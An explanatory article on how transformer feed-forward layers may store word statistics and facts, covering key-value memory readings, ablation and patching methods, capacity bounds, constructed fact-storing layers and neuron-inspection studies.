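# What transformer feed-forward layers store, and what happens when they are removed

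## What a feed-forward layer computes and how its role is tested

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to assign a probability to every token that could come next. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Feed-forward layers are often called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Researchers often credit them with a model's knowledge and attention layers with its reasoning. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) examines this division. Whether it holds depends on what "knowledge" covers and on how much we can infer from removing a layer.

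### The arithmetic of one layer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this description standard. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

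An attention layer compares the current position with earlier ones and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the current position's vector. The feed-forward layer that follows receives only that vector, so it can respond to an earlier word only if attention has already added information about that word. Models can learn some word statistics without either kind of layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers, only the first vector and the unembedding, can still learn a table of which token tends to follow which. They add that this direct path remains in larger models, where it often helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

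Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

output = V·f(K·x)

where x is the residual vector at one position, K is a matrix with m rows of d numbers, f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each of the m results, and V is a matrix that turns those m numbers back into d. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, d was 512, m was 2,048, and f was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

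Each of the m hidden units is a neuron. Write k₁ for the first row of K, v₁ for the first column of V, and so on, and the formula becomes a sum over neurons:

output = f(k₁·x)·v₁ + f(k₂·x)·v₂ + … + f(kₘ·x)·vₘ

The vector k₁ is the first neuron's key. Its dot product with the input x is large when x points the same way, and this product determines the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies the neuron's value, the vector v₁, by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

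In a small example, d = 2 and the layer has two neurons, with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (−1, 1) and values v₁ = (0, 2) and v₂ = (3, 0). The vocabulary has only two tokens, and the first number in the residual vector is the logit for "be" and the second is the logit for "the". Suppose x = (2, 1) after the word "to". The dot products of x with the keys are 2 and −1, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is 2·(0, 2) = (0, 4). Adding this to the residual stream gives (2, 5), which raises the probability of "the" from 27% to 95%. If x is (1, 3) instead, both neurons are active, with activations 1 and 2. The output is then (6, 2), the stream becomes (7, 5), and "be" is the more likely token.

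Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) developed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* and then inspected the keys and values of a real model. They note that older designs called key-value memories use softmax, which makes the weights on the keys add up to a fixed total, whereas any number of feed-forward neurons can be fully active at once.

Being able to write a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory proves little about storage. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) revived a result from the 1960s that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written this way. Each training step adds to the weight matrix the product of an input vector and an error signal. The trained layer's response to a new input x is therefore the response of its initial weights plus a sum of old error signals, each weighted by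 how well x matches the training input that produced it. This applies to the matrices in attention layers as well as to K and V. If feed-forward layers are special, it must be because of what their keys and values contain, or how many there are.

Most current models use a gated version of the formula. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, added a third matrix, G, so that the layer computes

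output = V·(s(G·x) ⊙ (K·x))

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In SwiGLU, the most popular variant, s is Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU. At equal size and with equal computation, SwiGLU lowered a standard measure of prediction error from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

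A ReLU neuron has one key and one value, and it can only add its value to the residual stream. A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector and a key. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) stress that a gated neuron can subtract its value as well as add it. If the gate vector's match with x is 3 and the key's match is −2, the neuron's activation is about −5.7, and the layer moves the residual stream away from whatever the value represents.

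In the ungated design, m is usually four times d. K and V then hold 4d² numbers each, or 8d² together, compared with 4d² for the four matrices of an attention layer (query, key, value and output). This is how Geva and colleagues calculate that feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Shazeer cut m by a third in the gated layers to keep the total number of parameters unchanged.

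The share can be far higher. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that feed-forward layers hold 114.71 billion of the larger model's 116.83 billion parameters (98%), while attention holds 0.96 billion. In the smaller model, the feed-forward share is 91%. Each layer of the larger model has 128 alternative feed-forward networks, or "experts", and a small routing matrix selects four of them for each token. Feed-forward layers account for about 3.6 billion of the 5.1 billion parameters used for a given token, which is close to the older figure of two-thirds.

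### Four kinds of content

These layers have so much capacity that they are the obvious place to look for what a model has memorised. But "memorised" covers at least four things, and a network could store each of them differently.

A distributional association is a regularity that holds across the training text regardless of context. For example, "the" is likely to follow "to". The simplest kind is a bigram, which predicts the next token from the current token alone. A model sees a vast number of examples of the same association during training, and getting it slightly wrong adds little to its loss.

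A fact links a subject and a relation to an answer, as "Madrid" and "country" are linked to "Spain". The name "Madrid" doesn't imply Spain, so the model has to store the link and retrieve it from wordings that may not have appeared in its training data. Recitation, unlike factual recall, requires exact wording, so a model that continues "Four score and seven years ago" through the rest of Lincoln's sentence must produce every token in order.

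Wrong labels are the most artificial of the four and in some ways the most revealing. An experimenter gives some training examples random answers, for instance marking a glowing film review "negative". No pattern elsewhere in the data supports these answers, so a network can fit this label noise only by memorising the examples one by one.

Learned word pairs and learned facts can overlap. "Obama" after "Barack" is both a bigram and part of a fact, so a model that had learned only the word pair would pass a careless test of the fact. Rewording the question helps to distinguish the two. Tests also need to separate out in-context recall. A model that predicts a name because it appeared three sentences earlier may not have stored anything about it.

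### Ways of testing a layer

The easiest test is to read the weights. Multiplying a neuron's value by the unembedding shows which tokens the neuron would promote if it fired. In the two-neuron example, v₁ raises the logit of "the" by 2 for every unit of activation. This test doesn't show how often the neuron fires or how later layers transform its output. It also assumes that vectors in the middle of the network encode information the same way as those at the end, an assumption that Geva and colleagues themselves call naive.

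Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a trained model and measuring what changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the deficit that follows damage to it. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a body of text, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input.

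Setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its mean can lead to different conclusions. In the example with x = (2, 1), zeroing the first neuron leaves the stream at (2, 1), and the model predicts "be". That neuron's activation is 2 for one input and 1 for the other, so its mean is 1.5. Fixing it at 1.5 gives (2, 4), and the model still predicts "the", with 88% probability. Most of the neuron's contribution for this input was a constant amount that both inputs receive, and zeroing removed that too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean "slightly more principled", since an activation of zero has no special meaning.

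Rank truncation simplifies a weight matrix without deleting any neurons. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of pieces. Each piece turns one direction of input into one direction of output, with a strength called its singular value, and truncation keeps only the strongest pieces. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), whose singular value is 4, and a piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose singular value is 2. The full matrix turns the input (1, 0) into (3, 1) and the input (0, 1) into (1, 3). With only the stronger piece left, both inputs produce (2, 2), the average of the two original outputs, so the difference between them is lost.

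It is a separate, empirical question whether the strong pieces of a real feed-forward matrix hold common content and the weak ones hold particular content. The question became pressing when LASER, which truncates the matrices of trained models, made some of their answers more accurate.

Activation patching, which swaps activations between runs, is more selective than zeroing a layer. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of a feed-forward layer, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output in place of the layer's own. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer's output carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Zeroing the layer would also have removed any information it carries about the text being in English or the sentence being about a location. Patching preserves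 what the two prompts share, so it detects only what differs between them.

A last approach trains a new model with its feed-forward layers frozen at their random starting values, or with none at all. This tests what the rest of the network can learn without trained feed-forward layers, but it does not show where an ordinary model stores information. Attention layers might store facts in the new model even if feed-forward layers store them in an ordinary one. Size also confounds the comparison, since dropping the feed-forward layers from an ordinary transformer removes about two-thirds of its parameters.

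### Necessary, sufficient and stored

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it removes the behaviour, and as sufficient if it produces the behaviour alone or when added to a minimal network that lacks it. Neither property implies the other. When two neurons each hold a copy of the same fact, either is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If a fact instead needs two neurons in sequence, both are necessary but neither is sufficient. Patching can test necessity by copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run, and sufficiency by copying them from the normal run into the altered one.

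Chang and Bergen tested for both sufficiency and necessity in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They found a set of weights, 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, that closely reproduces bigram predictions (a correlation of 0.96) when every other weight outside the embeddings and normalisation steps is set to zero. Removing that set from the full model severely degrades its predictions, while removing a random set of the same size and layout has almost no effect. Few claims about trained models are this well supported, but the evidence for sufficiency is weaker than it looks. The same search reached a correlation of 0.986 on a network with trained embeddings and unembedding but random weights everywhere else, when there was no pressure to keep the set small. The search can therefore assemble a behaviour from weights that never learned it, so the argument has to rest mainly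 on the ablation.

Ablation can also mislead, because a model may need a layer to recall a fact that is stored elsewhere. If zeroing a feed-forward layer stops a model from placing Madrid in Spain, the layer may have stored that fact, or it may only have prepared or passed on something needed by the component that stores it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Removing the head stops the model from producing "Prize", even though the neuron stores the link.

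The replacement value can also cause damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, in which the inserted value gives later layers misleading information or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. They therefore search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on a task in which GPT-2 small must predict who received an apple. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean. By that measure, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the inserted zero rather than the lost information.

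Comparisons between components may depend less on the ablation method than absolute figures do. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing neurons tied to one domain hurt performance in that domain more than removing neurons tied to other domains did. This pattern held for zero ablation, mean ablation and swapped activations.

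Removing a layer may also hurt a task because every task needs that layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the components that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Removing them usually did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. Yet with one of the paper's two selection methods, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components. Individual neurons were far more task-specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward layers. A large drop in factual recall after removing a whole feed-forward layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has a specific role in recalling facts, unless the experimenter also shows that unrelated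 abilities survived.

A small drop can also mislead, because other components can make up for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents this, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that the compensation restores about 70% of the lost effect. The removal may also have left some of the targeted information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied experiments that train a probe, a small classifier, to find the direction in a layer's activations that encodes some quantity, and then delete that direction. In every case, a new probe fitted after the deletion recovered the quantity as accurately as the original had. When Jiang erased the quantity more thoroughly, most of the task performance turned out to depend on representations that had looked irrelevant.

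## How a two-layer network can hold a table of facts

Ablation can help locate facts in a layer, but it can't show how two matrices would hold thousands of unrelated facts. The mathematical explanation starts with a single matrix.

### One matrix as a lookup table

Suppose every subject and every answer has its own vector of d numbers. Multiplying an answer vector a by a subject vector s written as a row (sᵀ) gives a d × d matrix. A linear associative memory adds up one such matrix for each stored pair:

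W = a₁s₁ᵀ + a₂s₂ᵀ + a₃s₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by a subject vector recalls the answer:

W·s₁ = (s₁·s₁)a₁ + (s₂·s₁)a₂ + (s₃·s₁)a₃ + …

If the subject vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, every term after the first is zero and the output is exactly a₁. The model then takes the dot product of the output with every answer vector, as the unembedding does, and picks the answer with the highest score.

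In a two-dimensional example, Madrid is (1, 0), Paris is (0, 1), Spain is (0, 1) and France is (1, 0). The memory W has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and it recalls both countries perfectly. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third subject has to overlap with the others. If Rome is (0.6, 0.8) and Italy is (−1, 0), adding this pair changes the rows of W to (−0.6, 0.2) and (1, 0). Madrid still returns Spain, which scores 1 against 0.6 for Italy, and Paris still returns France, which scores 0.2 against 0 for Spain. But Rome gives (−0.2, 0.6), on which Spain scores 0.6 and Italy 0.2, so the memory wrongly returns Spain.

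This interference is much milder in high dimensions. Two random unit vectors with d = 100 have a dot product that averages 0 and is typically about 0.1 in size (1/√d). Suppose W holds F pairs of such vectors. The right answer scores 1 on average. A wrong answer scores 0 on average, with a spread that has several sources. Its overlap with the right answer contributes a variance of 1/d, and so does the overlap between its own subject and the one in the query. Each remaining pair contributes a product of two small overlaps, with variance 1/d². The standard deviation of a wrong score is therefore about

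√(F/d² + 2/d)

With 100 pairs, the standard deviation is 0.17, so a wrong answer would have to score almost six standard deviations above the mean to reach 1, and recall is reliable. With 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation is 0.35 and there are 999 wrong answers, the highest of which typically scores about 1.1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 3% of recalls fail at 300 pairs, 20% at 500 and almost two-thirds at 1,000.

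Capacity grows quickly with the vectors' dimension, d. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, F/d² is the same as for 100 pairs at d = 100, so recall is just as reliable, whereas vectors at right angles would allow only 1,000 pairs. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved more generally that with random vectors, the number of pairs can grow in proportion to d², the number of entries in W, apart from logarithmic factors. One step of gradient descent on a simple loss is enough to learn W.

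### What the nonlinearity adds

Adding a second matrix alone doesn't increase capacity, because V·(K·x) equals (V·K)·x, and V·K is a single d × d matrix no matter how many neurons lie in between. A feed-forward layer applies a nonlinearity between the two matrices, which prevents them from being combined into one, so capacity can grow with the number of neurons m.

The layer can also make partial matches count for less by weighting each stored answer by the square of the overlap between its subject and the query. An exact match still counts as 1, but an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01. For 1,000 pairs at d = 100, the spread of a wrong score falls from 0.35 to about 0.12, and the highest wrong score is usually below 0.4. Gated neurons that multiply two dot products can compute these squares exactly, with one neuron for each distinct product of two coordinates, or 5,050 in total. The extra capacity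 therefore requires more parameters, since the output matrix has 505,000 entries, compared with 10,000 in W.

The linear memory also has trouble when many subjects share an answer. If 500 of the 1,000 subjects were born in London, London's score for anyone else is the sum of 500 small overlaps, with a spread of 0.1 × √500, or about 2.2, which is larger than the correct answer's score of 1. Cubing the overlaps before adding them reduces the spread to 0.08. Nichani and colleagues therefore assume a different answer for every subject in their theorem for the linear memory. They prove without that assumption that a feed-forward layer with m neurons can store a number of pairs proportional to m·d, again up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses polynomial nonlinearities, but the ReLU layers they trained showed the same growth.

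In their construction the neurons' keys are random and each value blends many answers, so a layer could hold every fact without any neuron that a researcher could label with a single fact. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses a more legible layer to study fine-tuning, with three neurons for every possible subject-answer pair. The input is the sum of two vectors, such as a subject and a relation, and each neuron squares the match between its key and that sum. A neuron whose key contains both vectors gets 2² = 4, while one whose key contains only the subject gets 1. This design needs 3n² neurons for n subjects and n answers, and it requires all the vectors to be at right angles to one another.

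### The price of arbitrary facts

How small could such a table be? Suppose there are F facts and each could have any of M answers. That allows M^F different tables. A network with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings, and it needs at least one setting for every table. So 2^(bP) must be at least M^F, and taking logarithms gives

b·P ≥ F·log₂M

A thousand facts with a thousand possible answers need about 10,000 bits. A million facts with a million possible answers need about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. When the number of possible answers grows along with the number of facts, F facts need on the order of F log F bits. When the answers come from a fixed list of 32, each fact needs 5 bits, however many facts there are. Nichani and colleagues also saw this in training, where capacity rose in direct proportion to m·d with 32 possible answers.

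The bound applies to total bits, so a network can store F facts with fewer parameters if each parameter holds more bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that roughly √F parameters can be enough. Nichani and colleagues point out that in constructions of this sort each parameter needs about √F bits of precision, so the total is still proportional to F. They consider such networks unlearnable at realistic precision. Measurements of trained transformers are consistent with each parameter holding a small, fixed amount of information. One series that Basareh and colleagues cite found about two bits per parameter.

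A model too small for the whole table does best to keep the most frequent facts. Nichani and colleagues proved a matching limit on the loss. If the facts' frequencies follow a power law with exponent α, the loss can fall no faster than B^(1−α) as the number of bits B grows.

All of this assumes that the facts are arbitrary. Real facts have regularities, so they take less capacity to store. For example, if Ann is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Ann. Basareh and colleagues found that small transformers used symmetric relations like this one to store more facts.

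### Attention can hold the table too

These arguments also apply to matrices outside feed-forward layers. Nichani and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer. Its input contains a subject and a relation somewhere among noise tokens, and it has to output the answer. With S subjects and R relations, there are S·R facts. They proved that the model can reach 100% accuracy if either the attention layer or the feed-forward layer has roughly as many parameters as there are facts.

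In both versions, the query and key matrices of the attention layer pick the subject and the relation out of the noise. In the feed-forward version, attention adds the two vectors, and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to the answer. In the attention version, the value and output matrices hold the table, and the feed-forward layer is not needed. The vector for "Madrid" raises the score of every answer about Madrid, such as Spain, the Manzanares river and the name of the mayor. The vector for "country" raises the score of every country, so only Spain gets both contributions.

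That trick requires the relations to have separate sets of answers. Suppose Alice was born in Paris and works in Rome, and other people were born in Rome. "Alice" raises the scores of both cities, and so does "born in", so the two cities tie. The theorem's result that attention can store facts as well as a feed-forward layer therefore rests on an assumption that many real relations violate.

In that setting, training results agreed with the theorem. The largest table that the models could learn grew linearly with their total parameter count, across many model shapes. On a fixed table of 1,024 facts, models with fewer feed-forward parameters could compensate with more attention parameters and stay near 100% accuracy, provided attention was large enough to filter out the noise.

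The theorem doesn't predict which of the two stores a model will fill when both are available. That may depend on where the gradients are largest. Nichani and colleagues analysed training in a simplified model that has only attention. When subjects far outnumber relations, the model first learns to respond to the relation alone, so it answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital. It learns to use the subject only later.

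### Writing the weights by formula

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford (2025) give recipes for the weights of a working fact-storing layer. They use a random matrix to compress each answer vector to a short code, whose length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of answers. The gated neurons act as an encoder that turns each subject vector into the code of its answer. A linear decoder then expands the code. The decoder can merge with the layer's output matrix, so the result is still an ordinary gated layer.

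The encoder uses a random gate matrix and a second input matrix found by solving a system of linear equations. A special case shows why this works. Suppose that every subject vector has a 1 in one place, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere, and that the layer should return 7 for the subject (1, −1, 0). A ReLU gate on each coordinate turns this vector into (1, 0, 0), so only the first row of the input matrix is active. If that row is (0, −7, 5), its dot product with the subject is 7. The subject (1, 0, −1) activates the same row and returns −5. The position of the 1 therefore selects a row of the matrix and the position of the −1 selects an entry in that row, so the matrix is a table.

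Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler recipe. "Hebbian memory" is another name for a sum of products like W. The steps are:

1. Fill the two input matrices of a gated layer with random numbers, so that each neuron multiplies two random projections of its input.
2. Run every subject vector through these neurons and record the activations.
3. Multiply each answer vector by the activations for its subject, written as a row, and add up the results to get the output matrix.

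This is the same linear memory, with the neurons' activations in place of the subject vectors. On average, the similarity between two subjects' activations equals the square of the overlap between their vectors, so the layer approximates the squaring described above without a neuron for every product.

Their analysis rests on the decoding margin, the right answer's score minus the highest wrong one. In the two-dimensional example the margin was 0.4 for Madrid, 0.2 for Paris and −0.4 for Rome, and a layer stores a table if every margin is positive. For subject and answer vectors that spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues proved that the smallest margin is at least

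1 − C·√(F log F / (m·d))

where C is a constant. Keeping this above zero takes a number of parameters on the order of F log F. Clustered vectors raise the cost. Dugan and colleagues had already found that a single measure of how well separated the answer vectors are predicted the required size of both constructed and trained layers, with an R² above 0.97.

| Method | Parameters for F facts | Vectors it assumes |
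|---|---|---|
| One neuron per fact | d·F | almost any |
| Nichani and colleagues | F·(log F)¹² | random, evenly spread |
| Dugan and colleagues | F·log F, more if answers cluster | almost any |
| Garcia and colleagues | F·log F, more if vectors cluster | any, but guarantee weakens with clustering |

Both Stanford recipes match the growth rate of the counting bound if each parameter counts as a fixed number of bits. Garcia and colleagues show that limited precision increases their total number of bits by another logarithmic factor.

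Layers trained by gradient descent still need fewer parameters than constructed ones. Dugan and colleagues' constructed layers needed about 20 times as many parameters as their trained ones to hold the same table. The gap shrank to about four times when they kept the encoder-decoder design but fitted both halves by gradient descent. The most efficient version of the 2026 recipe, which replaces the random input matrices with ones found by least squares, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer.

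The shared growth rate is weak evidence that trained layers use either mechanism, because any efficient storage method would grow at the rate of the bound. Garcia and colleagues also prove that every feed-forward layer is exactly a Hebbian memory after its activations are rescaled, if the examples vary enough for the rescaling to exist. But the "stored" answers in this proof are whatever the layer already outputs, so the result also holds for a layer that has learned no facts, much like the older result that Irie and colleagues revived.

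### Inside a transformer block

In a transformer, attention always mixes the subject vector with traces of the surrounding words before it reaches the layer, and this noise can't be tolerated when the margin is barely above zero. Garcia and colleagues tested this with 2,048 facts and d = 128, using trained layers of increasing width. The layer alone stored the whole table as soon as its smallest margin became positive, but the block as a whole became accurate only at greater widths, where the margin was well above zero. The noise from attention also grew with the number of distracting tokens.

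Increasing the number of facts a layer can store can make them harder for a transformer to retrieve. Dugan and colleagues increased this capacity by spreading the answer vectors further apart before fitting the layer. The resulting layers were more sensitive to small changes in their input, and transformers retrieved a smaller share of the facts stored in them.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues also had to stop the rest of the transformer from learning the facts. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, they removed the residual connections so that information could not bypass the feed-forward layer, and fixed attention's value and output matrices so that these could not store facts too. To test whether the model had learned to look facts up, they replaced its feed-forward layer with one that held a different table. The model immediately gave the new answers more than 99% of the time.

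Garcia and colleagues compared this test with ordinary accuracy on the training facts, where attention could also contribute. Measured by ordinary accuracy, models with the same number of feed-forward parameters stored two to eight times as many facts. The researchers suspect that the attention weights stored some of these facts, which Nichani and colleagues' theorem allows.

Swapping the layer can also edit facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 16,384 book-author pairs, changed up to 10% of the authors, trained a new feed-forward layer on the revised table and inserted it without adjusting anything else. They compared this with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which change chosen facts by altering the weights of an existing layer. Each method's score combines its accuracy on the edited facts, on rewordings of them and on the facts that should have stayed the same. With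 10% of the facts edited, swapping scored 0.999, AlphaEdit 0.550, MEMIT 0.005 and ROME 0.003. Swapping raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 2% on words that were not authors' names.

The comparison favors swapping because swapping starts from the complete table of facts, including the 90% that don't change. Nobody has such a table for a pretrained model. The transformer also had a separate small component for ordinary wording, so its fact layer could hold little besides facts. When a layer built by formula replaced the trained one, swapping still scored above 0.98, compared with 0.847 for the best rival method, but the layer needed twice as many neurons.

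### When the embeddings hold the facts

These proofs show that a feed-forward layer can hold a table of facts and how large the layer must be, but not that trained language models store facts this way. Garcia, Liu and colleagues list that as an open question in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*. The constructions also take the subject and answer vectors as given, while a real model learns its token vectors, or embeddings, along with its other weights.

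*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction that stores the facts in the subject embeddings. Each subject's embedding consists of blocks, one for each relation, and each block encodes the answer for that relation. The feed-forward layer contains no facts and only has to let through the block for the relation being asked about. Its width needs to grow only with the number of relations and the logarithm of the number of subjects.

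Gradient descent found a solution of this kind. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations and random answers. After training, a simple linear map could read each answer from the subject's embedding. They then froze the feed-forward layer, made up new facts and computed new subject embeddings to encode them. The frozen layer retrieved many of the new answers without further training, which it could not have done if it stored the original facts. When they kept the subject embeddings fixed at random values during training, the models needed larger vectors (512 numbers rather than 128 for 16 relations) and had to store the table in their other weights. The same architecture can therefore store facts in different places, depending on which parts are trained.

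The counting bound still holds, because the embedding table grows with the number of subjects. In tests with up to 49,920 facts, Basareh and colleagues found that the vector size needed to memorise a table grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The same caution applies to this result, because their models also learned their embeddings, and the embedding table grew with the number of facts.

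Embeddings are a poor place to store answers that require several steps. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass, a model that relies on embeddings would have to store the answer to every two-step question about x in x's embedding. With 100 relations, that makes 10,000 answers per subject. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model without such large embeddings has to hold much of the table in its attention and feed-forward weights, unless it can write out the intermediate answer.

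The two kinds of storage also fail differently when the model is too small. At a matched accuracy of about 57%, 84% of errors with learned embeddings gave a different fact about the right subject, such as a birthplace instead of a workplace, compared with 39% of errors with fixed embeddings.

It is less clear how far this applies to full-sized language models, where a name often spans several tokens and has no single embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models to read facts from the vector at the last token of a name. For facts about people, the probes scored 0.44 on the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. The best layer was usually between half and four-fifths of the way through the network. The attention and feed-forward layers below that point must produce the improvement, but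 the probes cannot separate their contributions.

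## What the weights and neurons of trained models show

Geva and colleagues studied what feed-forward layers learn in training by inspecting the keys and values of a 16-layer transformer. The model has 247 million parameters, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer and 65,536 in all, and was trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their account of feed-forward layers as key-value memories comes from this one model.

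### What makes a neuron fire

The researchers picked ten neurons at random from each layer. They ran every opening of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") through the model and kept the 25 that activated each neuron most strongly. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared, and marked each pattern as shallow, such as a recurring word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

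All 160 neurons had at least one pattern, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted a pattern. One neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", one in the sixth to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last layer to texts that were about television shows but shared no wording. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. In a separate test on 1,600 neurons, deleting the last word of a text changed a neuron's activation less in the upper layers, which is consistent with this shift.

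The perfect score is partly due to a lenient standard. A pattern counted if it appeared in just three of the 25 texts, only one person judged each neuron, and nobody labelled a control set of random texts. The 25 texts are also an extreme sample. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer of this model, so the average neuron must fire on at least ten million of the roughly hundred million openings in the training set.

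*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used an automated test to measure how easily one neuron's texts can be told apart from another's in a newer model, Gemma 3 4B. Neurons scored well when the test used only the texts that activated them most strongly, and noticeably worse when it used texts from the whole range of activations. The texts that activated a neuron more weakly tended to fall into several clusters, each coherent but unrelated to the others. A label based on the top texts can therefore be wrong about most of what the neuron does, even if it describes those texts accurately.

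### What a neuron adds

If a neuron stores what follows a pattern, its value vector should promote the token that comes next in the texts that activate it. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix and compared the top-ranked token with the next token in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%.

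A random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would match 0.0004% of the time, so 3.5% is far above chance. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because common words match often regardless of the key. Pairing each key with another neuron's value would have been a stricter comparison. Even in the best layer, the top token was wrong for more than 96% of neurons.

The match was better among the 100 values that most strongly favoured one token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the favoured token was the next word in at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest texts. A neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", which was the next word in 92% of its texts, such as one ending "owing in large". Another in layer 13 promotes "extratropical", which was the next word in 4% of its texts.

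A single neuron usually does not determine a layer's output. In at least 68% of 4,000 test texts, no neuron in the layer had the same top token as the layer itself. When one did match, 60% of the predictions were very common words such as "the" or "of", and 43% of the texts had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may "cache" very common patterns, while other predictions require many neurons. If so, word statistics should be the easiest content to find in single neurons.

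In their follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) no longer required a value to predict the next word. They asked instead whether its 30 highest-ranked tokens have something in common. One value in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another promotes "which", "whose" and "whom". Annotators looked for themes shared by at least four of the 30 tokens, in 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2. They also labelled random vectors with the same mean and spread as the values.

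| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens that fit a theme, real values | 55.1% | 37% |
| Top tokens that fit a theme, random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

Real value vectors are clearly more coherent than random ones, even in the lower layers. But almost two-thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no theme, and annotators found themes even in random vectors. The researchers think they undercounted themes, because annotators had to judge rare words and word fragments without context.

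The follow-up also tested whether feed-forward layers determine the prediction by raising a token's score or by lowering the scores of its rivals. In 2020 the same group had guessed that the layers might "veto" leading candidates. The new test measured the ten most influential neurons in a layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When the layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, the largest increase that one of these neurons made to the token's score averaged 8.5 logits, and the largest decrease averaged 4.9. When a leading token lost first place, the largest increase to its score averaged 4.0 logits and the largest decrease 3.6, and the average change was close to zero, so displaced tokens mostly lost because the scores of other tokens rose.

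An intervention provides causal evidence for these readings. Geva and colleagues found ten values in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their neurons at a high activation while the model generated text. On prompts that tend to produce abusive text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten values selected with an automated toxicity grader reduced the share only to 52.7%, so the choice of values mattered.

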